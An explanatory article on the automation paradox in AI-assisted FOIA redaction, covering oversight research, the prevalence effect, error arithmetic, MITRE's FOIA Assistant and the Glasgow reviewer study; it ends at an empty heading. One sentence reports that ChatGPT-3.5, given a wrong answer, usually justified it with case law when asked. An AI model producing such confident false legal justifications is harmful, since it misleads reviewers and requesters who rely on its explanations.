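# The automation paradox in legal AI: how more capable systems can weaken human oversight

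## Why a better system can be checked less well

The automation paradox is the claim that as an automated system improves, the people overseeing it become less able to catch its remaining errors. The idea comes from studies of industrial control rooms and cockpits. It is now relevant to courts, government agencies and law offices, where software recommends a decision on each item in a file and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation.

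A records officer in a US federal agency might have to release a forty-page email thread. Software has already read it and proposed blacking out eleven passages, with a legal reason for each, which the officer clicks to accept or reject. Ten of the proposals are right, but the eleventh would hide the name of an official whose role is public, and the software has missed a private citizen's home address on page 31. When the software was new and often wrong, the officer read every page. Now it is nearly always right and thirty more threads are waiting, so she may not read as closely. Much writing on the paradox fails to distinguish whether she still finds the address from whether the agency's releases as a whole have got worse since the software improved.

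### How records reach the public

A freedom of information request asks a public body for records it holds. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Under the US Act, anyone may ask, citizen or not, and the agency typically has 20 working days to respond, according to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*. Staff search for the records and check them against nine exemptions, which are legal grounds for withholding information. They should also consider whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. The agency then tells the requester by letter whether it is releasing all, some or none of the records, according to FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*.

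The reading stage is called sensitivity review. Exemptions can apply to portions of a record, so the review usually produces a document with some passages redacted (blacked or whited out). The agency must tell the requester which exemption it relies on, usually with a marking such as B(1) beside the gap, according to the University of Washington's guide *Appeal process*.

A reviewer can make two opposite errors. Wrongful release discloses material that the agency should have withheld, such as the address on page 31, and nobody can undo the disclosure once the file is out. Wrongful withholding redacts material that the public had a right to see. A requester can appeal, but has to argue without seeing the redacted words.

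When software suggests redactions, leaving a passage unmarked amounts to recommending its release. Reviewers can catch an unnecessary redaction more easily than a missed one, because the unnecessary one is marked on the page. To find a missed redaction, they have to read the unmarked text as if no software had checked it.

### What effective oversight requires

Human oversight is effective when the reviewer can notice a wrong recommendation, has the power and time to change it, and does so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) break this into four conditions and hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if all four are met.

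Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. If the officer rejects a box, the released document has to change. A button that records her objection but leaves the draft unchanged is what the paper calls a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, including what the passage says, what the exemption covers and where the software tends to fail. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. The paper's example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. An officer whose manager counts only pages cleared may prioritize clearing pages instead.

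Better software does not affect the first condition, since the reject button works as well as before. Any damage it does to oversight comes through the reviewer's knowledge, attention and motive, which are much harder to inspect than a button.

The four conditions describe the overseer, who might meet them reasonably well and still miss errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also distinguish error detection, which is spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them, from what they call synergy, where the person also leaves good outputs alone and person and system together may outperform either alone. A reviewer who is good at detecting errors can still fail to achieve synergy by overriding too many good outputs.

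### From control rooms to AI agents

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the original argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly monitoring, plus taking over when something breaks.

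Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators will also not watch an automatic controller properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most serious difficulty is that the plant uses a computer because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge asked by what standard people could decide which of the computer's decisions to accept if their own judgement was inadequate for making those decisions, and she called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may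 require the greatest spending on training.

Only some of this applies to document review. A plant operator has to understand a changing situation and act within seconds or minutes, while the records officer can in principle read a page as slowly as she likes. The impossible-task argument is also strongest where the rules can be fully specified, so that a computer applies them faster and more exactly than anyone could check. Exemptions often depend on context and on a judgement about harm, where an experienced reviewer may well know better than the software. The points about tedious monitoring, systems with long good records, and unused skill apply fully to the records officer.

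*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates the argument for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally stop to ask for permission. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who face repeated approval prompts develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve, and over time they lose the skills they need to check it. The paper also describes a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge discussed. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers end up teaching the system to produce work that is easy to approve without careful checking.

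Mitchell and her co-authors also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply in part that judging a document returned by a search engine is far less demanding than following an agent's plan while it runs. That is a fair answer for agents, but adaptation looks more plausible for redaction, because checking a page with boxes on it is much closer to judging a search result.

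*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 article published by the World Economic Forum, states the thesis more boldly: "Capability and oversight risk rise together." The article gives its author's views, not the Forum's. It argues that people become competent to oversee work by practising it, and the system now does the work that gave them practice. But a reviewer who catches a smaller share of errors does not necessarily let more through, because the number missed also depends on how many errors there are.

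### Why checking weakens

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists have called learned carelessness. The harm is over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation on an item that the person would have judged correctly unaided. Automation bias also affects professional pilots. The World Economic Forum article cites classic simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the fault was available.

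The bias gets worse when correcting an error takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong annotations when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Redaction tools can easily create the same imbalance, because accepting a suggested box takes one click, while adding a missing one means finding the passage, marking it and choosing an exemption. Sterz and colleagues also worry that people who must write a report after each override (a decision that differs from the recommendation) may not speak up when they doubt they could justify it.

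Time pressure limits how carefully even a suspicious reviewer can check. US agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, 13.7% more than the year before, and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. That growth rate implies about 1.5 million requests in fiscal 2024, when agencies employed 5,638 full-time FOIA staff, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. That is roughly 266 requests per person, or about one every working day, and a single request can cover thousands of pages. An office with that workload will probably use the time that better software saves to start the next request rather than recheck the last one.

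Skill fades more slowly. Bainbridge noted that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. She also worried that the first people to supervise an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would never acquire. The equivalent in a records office is a new hire who has accepted ten thousand suggested redactions but never marked up a file from scratch.

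### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets simply because the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. When half the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one display in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

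For the records officer the target is a wrong recommendation, so every improvement in the software makes her targets rarer.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three changes that later work has found in searchers when targets are rare: they give up sooner, they demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, and their eyes go less readily to features that the target would have. Showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not reduce the effect, and forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate it. Haste may still explain part of it, since searchers who are allowed to take back their last answer can catch some of their own misses.

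Experts, too, miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight by at least one. The paper admits that the comparison is flawed because the two settings differed in more than prevalence, and the laboratory readers knew that no patient's care was at stake. One would expect that knowledge to make them more careless, but they missed fewer cancers.

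The size of the effect varies a lot with the task. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Adding people may not help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups of annotators showed the same pattern as individuals, and where most individuals missed the target, pooling their answers made the result worse.

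None of these experiments involved reading. A wrongly boxed sentence looks no different from a correctly boxed one, and judging it takes legal knowledge as well as close attention. The prevalence effect is good reason to expect records officers to miss a larger share of errors as errors get rarer, but it is not a basis for estimating how much larger.

### The falling return on checking

Even an unbiased reviewer who could spot every error would have reason to check a better system less. Suppose an agency pays a bonus for each correct decision. Checking earns the reviewer something only when the software was wrong, so if the software's error rate falls by 90%, so does the reward for the same effort. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. One consequence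 is that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the system's error rate. Better formulas slow this growth, but under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, the necessary payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Most records officers receive a salary and no bonus. They check out of professional pride and fear of a scandal, but checking satisfies that pride or prevents a scandal only when there is an error to find.

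*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, uses a simple model to calculate the error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile. It assumes that a checker's chance of having found an existing error grows with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The threshold error rate is then κ / (c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error, c is the loss from letting it through and R is the time needed to repair it, all measured in minutes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, checking is worthwhile as long as the system is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time.

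The result depends heavily on whose loss c measures. A leaked address may seriously harm the person who lives there but barely affect the reviewer. If the reviewer bears only 60 of those 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 5 / 50, or 10%, and she will stop checking a system that gets one item in ten wrong. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment outside law, found broadly similar behaviour in recruiters, who put in less effort when they received better AI recommendations.

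### The arithmetic of errors left

Three quantities determine how many of a system's errors survive review. Let N be the number of items, e the system's error rate, and m the miss rate, meaning the share of the system's errors that the reviewer fails to correct. Then

errors left = N × e × m.

The table applies this to 10,000 items, with the reviewer spending one minute on each. The rates are illustrative.

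| System error rate (e) | Miss rate (m) | System errors | Caught | Left | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | about 17 minutes |
| 1% | 90% | 100 | 10 | 90 | about 17 hours |
| 5% | 90% | 500 | 50 | 450 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Between the first row and the second, the reviewer goes from catching six errors in ten to catching one in ten, and each catch takes sixty times as much labour. Yet the public gets 90 wrong decisions instead of 400. In the third row the reviewer is as inattentive as in the second, but the software's error rate has fallen only from 10% to 5%, so 450 wrong decisions get through, 50 more than with the worse software in the first row.

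### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that reviewers miss a larger share of the system's errors as the system improves. The strong claim, that final decisions get worse, requires this miss rate to rise by a larger factor than the system's error rate falls. For example, if the error rate halves, the miss rate has to more than double.

The strong claim has a limit because the miss rate, m, cannot exceed 100%. In the first row of the table, software and reviewer together leave 4% of items wrong (10% × 40%). Any new system with an error rate below 4% will beat that even if nobody checks its output. Only a system with an error rate between 4% and 10% can make things worse, and at 5% it does so only if the miss rate exceeds 80%. This range is wider for an office that used to check well. If the reviewer had originally missed just 10% of errors, the final error rate would have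 been 1%, and any new system with an error rate between 1% and 10% could make things worse. So the strong claim is most credible where the improvement is modest and the old reviewers were good.

The prevalence experiments mostly support only the weak claim. In Wolfe's 2005 study, the miss rate rose from 16% to 30% when targets went from one in ten displays to one in a hundred, so missed targets fell from 1.6 to 0.3 per hundred displays. The baggage game comes closer to supporting the strong claim. Its miss rate rose about ninefold, from 8% to 73%, while the two frequency cut-offs differ only about sevenfold. But the cut-offs are limits rather than averages, so the true difference in frequency was probably larger, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

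Theoretical models place the dividing line at what the reviewer believes about the system. In Lijo's model, a checker who knows the true error rate and acts on it ends up with the same share of drafts wrong after checking however good the system is, until the system's own error rate drops below the threshold. With the figures above, facing a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the checker spends about 12 minutes on each draft and misses 8.5% of the errors. At 1% the checker spends under a minute and misses 85%. The final error rate is 0.85% both times. The weak claim holds dramatically, the strong claim fails, and nobody has been careless. (If the checker stops at the first error found, a better system lets slightly more through, but the difference is small.)

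A better system can let more errors through if the checker trusts it too much. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the checker believes it is 0.5%. That is below the threshold, so the checker stops checking and every error gets through, about six times as many as before, even though the system makes half as many. Lijo tested over-trust with AI reviewers, so the result says little about people, but it went in the predicted direction. A reviewer told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it did let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and doing more projects. Total performance rises as the AI improves if the worker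 judges the AI accurately, and rises more slowly if the worker underrates it. If the worker overrates it, performance can fall over a certain range of improvement.

Forming an accurate belief about a system's error rate takes many audits, however. By Lijo's calculation, an office would need about 352 audited drafts in a row without an error, all of the same kind of work, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

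A reviewer's miss rate can also rise without any change in her attention or skill. Suppose the first system made 1,000 errors, of which 600 were obvious, and the reviewer caught exactly those. An upgrade that eliminates the obvious errors leaves the 400 subtle ones, which she still misses. Her miss rate rises from 40% to 100%, but the releases contain the same 400 errors as before. To show that attention has slipped, a study has to put the same errors in front of reviewers under both conditions, as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 cancers.

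### What the formula leaves out

The product N × e × m counts only the system's errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers also introduce errors by overriding correct recommendations, and this matters more as the system improves because there are more correct recommendations to override. With 10,000 items and an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who misses 90% of errors catches ten. If she also overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct recommendations, she adds 99 new errors, and the office would have had fewer errors without the review. The prevalence effect partly offsets this problem, since people who seldom see a target also raise fewer false alarms. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although the difference could have been due to chance.

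The formula also treats all errors as equal. Four hundred needless redactions of job titles do less harm than one informant's name left visible, so an upgrade that removes the needless redactions but still misses the name will improve the error count by more than it reduces the harm. Sensitivity review therefore needs at least separate counts of wrongful releases and wrongful withholdings, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other.

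The total number of errors also doesn't show how they cluster. Tired human reviewers tend to make scattered mistakes, and a colleague reading the next file may get the same point right. Software that misreads an exemption will misread it in every file with the same feature, at every agency that bought the product. A 1% error rate across 10,000 documents could mean 100 unrelated mistakes, or that every document from one type of complainant is released with the complainant's name visible.

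## The FOIA Assistant: what US records analysts asked for

Software can recognise a phone number by its format, and a reviewer can confirm the suggestion at a glance. Internal government deliberations, which Exemption 5 of the US FOIA protects, are harder to recognise because the same sentence may be exempt in one document and public in another. MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs US federally funded research centres, built a tool, the FOIA Assistant, that suggests redactions of such deliberations. While designing it, MITRE asked FOIA analysts, the agency staff who do sensitivity review, what help they wanted. The analysts wanted support for their own judgement and resisted anything that seemed to automate it.

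### The deliberative process privilege

Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold memos and letters, within or between agencies, that they would not normally have to hand over in a lawsuit. They most often invoke its deliberative process privilege. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the privilege has three purposes: to encourage frank discussion between junior and senior staff, to keep proposals from coming out before the agency adopts them, and to avoid confusing the public with reasons that were not the real grounds for a decision. The privilege does not apply to records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

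*Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) sets out the steps an analyst follows. The analyst first checks that the author and all the recipients work in the executive branch, which (with minor exceptions) makes the record internal. The analyst then asks whether the whole record is both predecisional and deliberative. A record is predecisional if it predates the agency's adoption of a policy, and deliberative if it is part of the give and take of reaching a decision, as a recommendation or an opinion is. If only some parts qualify, the agency may withhold those parts but must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them, which normally includes the facts.

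Ideally, the analyst reviews each document line by line. According to the paper, however, a first review often ends in one decision for the whole document, and analysts read paragraph by paragraph only on appeal. Unaided review therefore probably withholds much that the public should see, and a tool that marks individual sentences could reduce that.

Analysts need to see the context around a highlighted sentence. Without it, they would misclassify two passages in files from the Clinton White House. The first says that parents will be able to download a maths and science quiz that autumn and give it to their children. Read alone, it is a statement of fact, which an agency would have to release. But it belongs to a list that follows the words "The president could:", so it describes an option under discussion, and the lawyer who labelled the documents for research marked it exempt. In the second,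 a letter, an outside advocacy group argues that states need more guidance on domestic violence and welfare. This is plainly an opinion, but it was never internal, so the exemption does not cover it.

### From word counts to language models

Both passages come from a public test collection that Baron and his co-authors built from about 500 documents in the Clinton Presidential Library. The documents belonged to two domestic policy advisers, Elena Kagan (now a Supreme Court justice) and Cynthia Rice. Baron, a lawyer who specialises in FOIA, labelled each paragraph as exempt or not. The team then trained several classifiers. The simplest ones count how often each word appears in a paragraph and learn which words make an exempt label more likely.

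Precision (P) is the share of the software's suggestions that are right, and recall (R) is the share of exempt passages that it finds. F1 combines them into one score, 2PR / (P + R). When the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and the same reviewer had labelled them, the best classifiers reached an F1 of 70% to 83%. When the team trained on one official's files and tested on the other's, the best scores fell to between 54% and 57%. One list of learned words suggests that the scores fell because the classifier had partly learned topics that happened to come up in the files. The list included "option" and "think", which do point to deliberation, but the classifier had also learned to associate "vouchers" with exempt text and "radiation" with releasable text.

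A second FOIA lawyer independently labelled 447 of the paragraphs and disagreed with Baron on 75 of them, about one in six. In 69 of those cases, the second lawyer would have withheld a paragraph that Baron would have released. Many of the disagreements were about talking points for officials' public appearances, on which courts have also reached different conclusions. The two lawyers resolved every disagreement by discussion, and both changed some labels. An analyst who overrides a suggestion under this exemption may therefore be correcting an error or just taking the other side of an open legal question, and counting overrides does not distinguish the two.

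General-purpose chatbots did not help at first. In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*, Baron, Rollings and Oard gave the Clinton paragraphs to ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023. Its best F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.70 for an older classifier and 0.62 for marking every paragraph exempt. When the researchers gave the model a wrong answer and asked it to justify that answer with case law, it usually did. That model is long obsolete, but an analyst should still not take a fluent legal explanation as evidence that a suggestion is right.

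In 2023, MITRE took a different approach. It trained BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word in light of the words around it, on individual sentences from the same Clinton files. A sentence counted as deliberative only if it would read that way in isolation. One example was a suggestion that the president could announce an expansion of the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. MITRE also left out documents from outside the executive branch. This made the task easier for software by removing its hardest part. The quiz passage contains no sentence that is deliberative in this sense, so a model that matched MITRE's labels perfectly would leave it unmarked. Across five experiments, BERT's median balanced accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of sensitive and non-sensitive items judged correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

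In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) reused MITRE's sentences to test Qwen3.5 9B, a language model small enough for an agency to run on its own hardware, without sending unreleased documents elsewhere. They tried eight ways of prompting the model. It did best when they asked it to reason step by step about whether the sentence was predecisional and deliberative, and showed it five sentences it had previously got wrong.

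| System | Unit judged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier (2021) | Paragraph | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2023) | Paragraph | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MITRE's BERT model (2023) | Sentence | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | Sentence | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The paragraph scores can't be compared with the sentence scores because the labels follow different rules, so BERT's 0.72 is not evidence of progress over the 0.70 above it. The two sentence scores use the same labels, but Larooij and Graus copied BERT's figures from MITRE's tests, in which the model had trained on other sentences from the same files. Qwen had only its five examples, all from other batches of documents. On the batch that had been hardest for earlier models, Qwen found 75% of the deliberative sentences, while BERT, trained on the other batches, found 57%. The first three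 rows are now out of date, and the fourth shows only what a small local model can do. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger.

Of 1,000 sentences like those in the test, about 287 are deliberative. Of the two sentence models, BERT would suggest redacting about 279 sentences, 75 of them wrongly, and miss 83 deliberative ones. Qwen would suggest redacting about 423, 194 of them wrongly, and miss 57. Larooij and Graus prefer extra wrong suggestions to extra misses, since failing to redact something sensitive can do more harm than suggesting too much. That is reasonable if the analyst rejects the wrong suggestions, but if the analyst accepts all of Qwen's, the agency will withhold about 423 sentences, nearly half of which should have been public.

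Real files may also contain fewer deliberative sentences than the test did. MITRE excluded one batch of the Clinton documents from its experiments because only 8% of the sentences in that batch were deliberative. If BERT made errors at the same rates on such a batch, more than 60% of its suggestions would be wrong.

Larooij and Graus also tried using more copies of the model to check the first one's answer. The checkers overturned 1,538 labels, improving 740 and making 798 worse. In particular, they too often cleared sentences for release.

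The automation paradox usually concerns software that is almost never wrong, and none of these systems is close to that. About one in four of BERT's suggestions would be wrong, often enough to keep an analyst suspicious of the highlighted text. But seeing those mistakes wouldn't help the analyst notice the 29% of deliberative sentences that BERT doesn't highlight.

### What three analysts asked for

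MITRE worked with a single federal agency, which provided three experts who had a combined 29 years of FOIA experience. The agency also supplied records it had already released, in both original and redacted form.

The first stage was a set of individual interviews. Each expert described how they normally worked, then went through an unredacted record that the agency had already reviewed and explained each redaction, while an interviewer asked for more detail. Their decisions depended on the type of record, who had requested it and whether it related to an open investigation, none of which a model can infer from a sentence in isolation. The experts redacted people's titles, but they did not regard every address as private, and they left the domain visible when they redacted a personal email address. MITRE noted that analysts at another agency might treat these details differently.

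The experts then ranked possible features by usefulness in a workshop. There, they objected to decision support that looked like an attempt to automate their professional judgement. They preferred features that would make them more aware of sensitive information in a record and help them judge it. In later sessions they sketched rough versions of the screen together, and MITRE built the prototype from those designs, adjusting it as the experts responded.

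MITRE also ran two card-sorting exercises. For Exemption 5, the experts sorted deliberative statements into three piles: likely exempt, likely not exempt, and needing more information. For Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, two of the experts ranked types of personal data by sensitivity, based on how unique the data is to one person and how easily someone could retrieve it. They also added types, such as biometric data and driving licences.

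The analysts had good reason to want to keep the decision. The model works from the wording of a sentence, while the exemption often depends on facts about the document and the request that only the analyst is likely to know. But three people from one agency are weak evidence about analysts in general, and they were describing what they wanted from a tool they had not yet used under a backlog. Their wish to keep the decision also secures only part of effective oversight. Of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, it preserves causal power and suggests fitting intentions, but an analyst who wants to exercise judgement may still stop doing so after hundreds of correct suggestions.

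### The resulting screen

The FOIA Assistant has three panels. The left one lists the documents in a request, with the number of pages, suggestions and accepted redactions in each. The middle one shows the document itself, with personal information highlighted in red, deliberative language in blue and dollar amounts in green. (Dollar amounts can fall under Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information.) The right one lists all the suggestions, which the analyst can filter by exemption or search by keyword.

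Analysts may accept, reject or ignore any suggestion, and the software blacks out suggested text only after they accept the suggestion. They can right-click a highlighted passage and choose from a menu, or use the list on the right, where ticking a box accepts a suggestion and clicking an X removes it. The space bar accepts the current suggestion, and a "Redact All" button accepts every suggestion currently shown in the list. For anything the software missed, the analyst draws a box on the page and chooses the exemption. Clicking "Release" produces the redacted file.

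Several of these features support judgement. The middle panel shows each suggestion in its place on the page, so an analyst looking at the quiz passage would also see the line that introduces it. The colours show which legal test to apply. The software redacts nothing by default, so an inattentive analyst who skips a suggestion releases the passage. This protects the public's right to know but puts privacy at risk. The drawing tool lets the analyst apply any exemption, including those the software does not look for.

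Other features make accepting a suggestion quicker than checking it. Pressing the space bar takes a fraction of a second, while deciding whether a sentence is predecisional may mean finding out when the agency made its decision. MITRE's published description mentions a shortcut key for accepting suggestions but not for rejecting them. The list on the right also encourages analysts to judge suggestions without the context on the page, which the exemption depends on.

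The risk of using "Redact All" depends on the filter. If a private mobile number appears sixty times in an email thread, an analyst who has checked it once can safely search for it and redact all sixty copies. If the analyst instead filters by Exemption 5 and presses the same button, the tool accepts every deliberative suggestion on the list, whether or not anyone has read it. At BERT's tested precision, about 27 in 100 of those redactions would be wrong. MITRE's fact sheet, *Freedom of Information Act Assistant* (2023), lists the filters for "mass approvals and rejections" among features that save analysts time and describes them as intended for repeated information. The published description mentions nothing that would limit the button to repeated text.

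Passages without highlighting are the larger worry. The model misses some sentences, and a page with no highlights may also contain material under one of the six exemptions that the tool does not cover, including law enforcement records and classified information. The 2023 version could not read scanned images unless they already had a text layer, so a scanned letter without one would have shown no highlights even if it was full of home addresses. The counts in the left panel could add to the problem because they leave out missed passages, so a document may seem finished once the analyst has dealt with every suggestion.

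The interface also lacks the card sort's third pile, where the experts put statements that needed more information. A passage on the screen is either highlighted or not. The published description mentions no mark for doubtful cases, and no confidence score or explanation to help an analyst decide which suggestions to check more closely.

### The untested benefit

MITRE's published study measured how well the model labelled sentences and recorded what the analysts said they wanted. It did not measure whether the tool improved analysts' decisions or how many of its errors they caught. MITRE's evidence that such a tool would help reviewers came from a University of Glasgow experiment, in which people reviewed faster and more accurately with a classifier whose balanced accuracy was 0.7. BERT scored higher than that, but MITRE left it to future work to test whether reviewers would benefit in the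 same way.

Baron and his co-authors had seen this gap in 2021. They thought the key question was how useful a classifier is to real FOIA reviewers, who have to deal with the law's ambiguity and their own discretion, and they hoped to study it. They also suggested uses for a classifier besides highlighting. It could move the records least likely to be exempt to the front of the queue. It could also learn from the analysts' finished decisions and point out inconsistent ones, which might expose both wrongful releases and wrongful withholdings. Because the analysts would decide first, the software could not influence those decisions, but this approach would lose the time savings that make highlighting attractive.

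Officials from several agencies had tested the FOIA Assistant by August 2023, according to eDiscovery Today's *Government Agencies Are Considering AI* (2023). MITRE's *Searching for Solutions* describes positive early feedback from a test inside an agency but gives no figures. MITRE's *Some U.S. Government Agencies Are Testing out AI* quotes Bradford Brown, who led the work, as calling the tool a "cognitive assistant" and saying that people would still have to make the decisions. That matches what the analysts had asked for, but it doesn't ensure careful review, because an analyst who presses "Redact All" is also responsible for the decision.

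MITRE does not appear to have published results from any of these tests, and its product page, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Assistant*, still describes the tool as an advanced prototype available for licensing. Without a record of which suggestions were wrong and what analysts did with them, the FOIA Assistant provides no evidence for or against even the weak claim that reviewers miss a larger share of errors as a system improves. Some agencies already use AI without that evidence. According to OGIS (2025), the federal FOIA ombudsman, 18.6% of agencies responding to a survey of records officers in early 2025 reported using AI or machine learning in FOIA processing. At least one newer system, described in HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, gives the analyst a reason for every suggestion.

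## The Glasgow experiment: reviewers given no, imperfect and perfect predictions

The University of Glasgow experiment that MITRE cited is the closest test in document review of how people's decisions change as a system improves. Eight people reviewed government documents with no software predictions, with predictions that were often wrong, and with predictions that were always right. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis published the main results in 2019 in *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*. In 2020 they added each reviewer's scores and speeds in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*.

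### Eight students and sixty documents

The documents were real internal UK government communications, which the researchers could use only under a non-disclosure agreement. The reviewers looked for material covered by two exemptions in the UK FOIA: Section 27, which protects international relations, and Section 40, which protects personal information. Expert reviewers from government departments had already judged every document, and the researchers treated those judgements as the right answers.

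The eight reviewers were students at the university, studying mainly politics or international law, according to McDonald's doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019). They knew the Act but were not professional reviewers. They had an hour of training and eight practice documents, after which the coordinator turned away one other candidate who had not understood the task well enough.

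Each student reviewed three batches of 20 documents, and five documents in each batch were sensitive. One batch came without predictions. In another, the classifier found three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15, a balanced accuracy of 0.7, which was roughly what real classifiers achieved at the time. In the remaining batch, the predictions matched the experts' judgements exactly. The order of the batches varied between students.

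The researchers simulated the classifier. They picked documents at random for it to get wrong, then checked by hand that the mistakes looked believable.

The screen showed the prediction and a confidence score above the document, so the students saw the recommendation before they read the document. To mark a document as sensitive, they had to highlight the sensitive text, but they could agree with a "Not Sensitive" prediction without highlighting anything. The researchers advised the students to read every document in full and warned them that the classifier could be wrong, but did not tell them how often.

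### Better predictions, better decisions

Each condition produced 160 judgements, 40 on sensitive documents and 120 on non-sensitive ones. The counts below are calculated from the individual rates that McDonald and colleagues reported in 2020.

| Predictions shown | Sensitive documents found (of 40) | Other documents cleared (of 120) | Students' errors | Classifier's own errors | Students' balanced accuracy | Words per minute |
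|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (32.5%) | 82 (68%) | 65 | – | 0.50 | 151 |
| Imperfect | 23 (57.5%) | 96 (80%) | 41 | 40 | 0.69 | 260 |
| Perfect | 34 (85%) | 93 (77.5%) | 33 | 0 | 0.81 | 244 |

Without predictions, the students flagged about a third of the sensitive documents and about a third of the others, so their judgements bore almost no relation to the experts'. But they agreed with one another moderately well, which suggests that they shared an idea of what counts as sensitive that differed from the experts'.

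Imperfect predictions made reviewers more accurate and much faster. At the average speeds in the table, a 500-word document took about 3 minutes 20 seconds without a prediction and just under two minutes with an imperfect one. Perfect predictions raised accuracy again but not speed. This second rise is less certain than the first. The 2019 paper found it statistically significant, but in 2020 the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons and no longer found it significant.

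With perfect predictions, the students wrongly released 6 sensitive documents, down from 17 with imperfect predictions, and wrongly withheld 27 documents that were not sensitive, up from 24. The second gain therefore came from finding more of the sensitive documents. McDonald and colleagues attribute most of it to the students correctly clearing more documents that were not sensitive, but their own table of individual rates shows that the students cleared fewer.

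### Ending up where the classifier started

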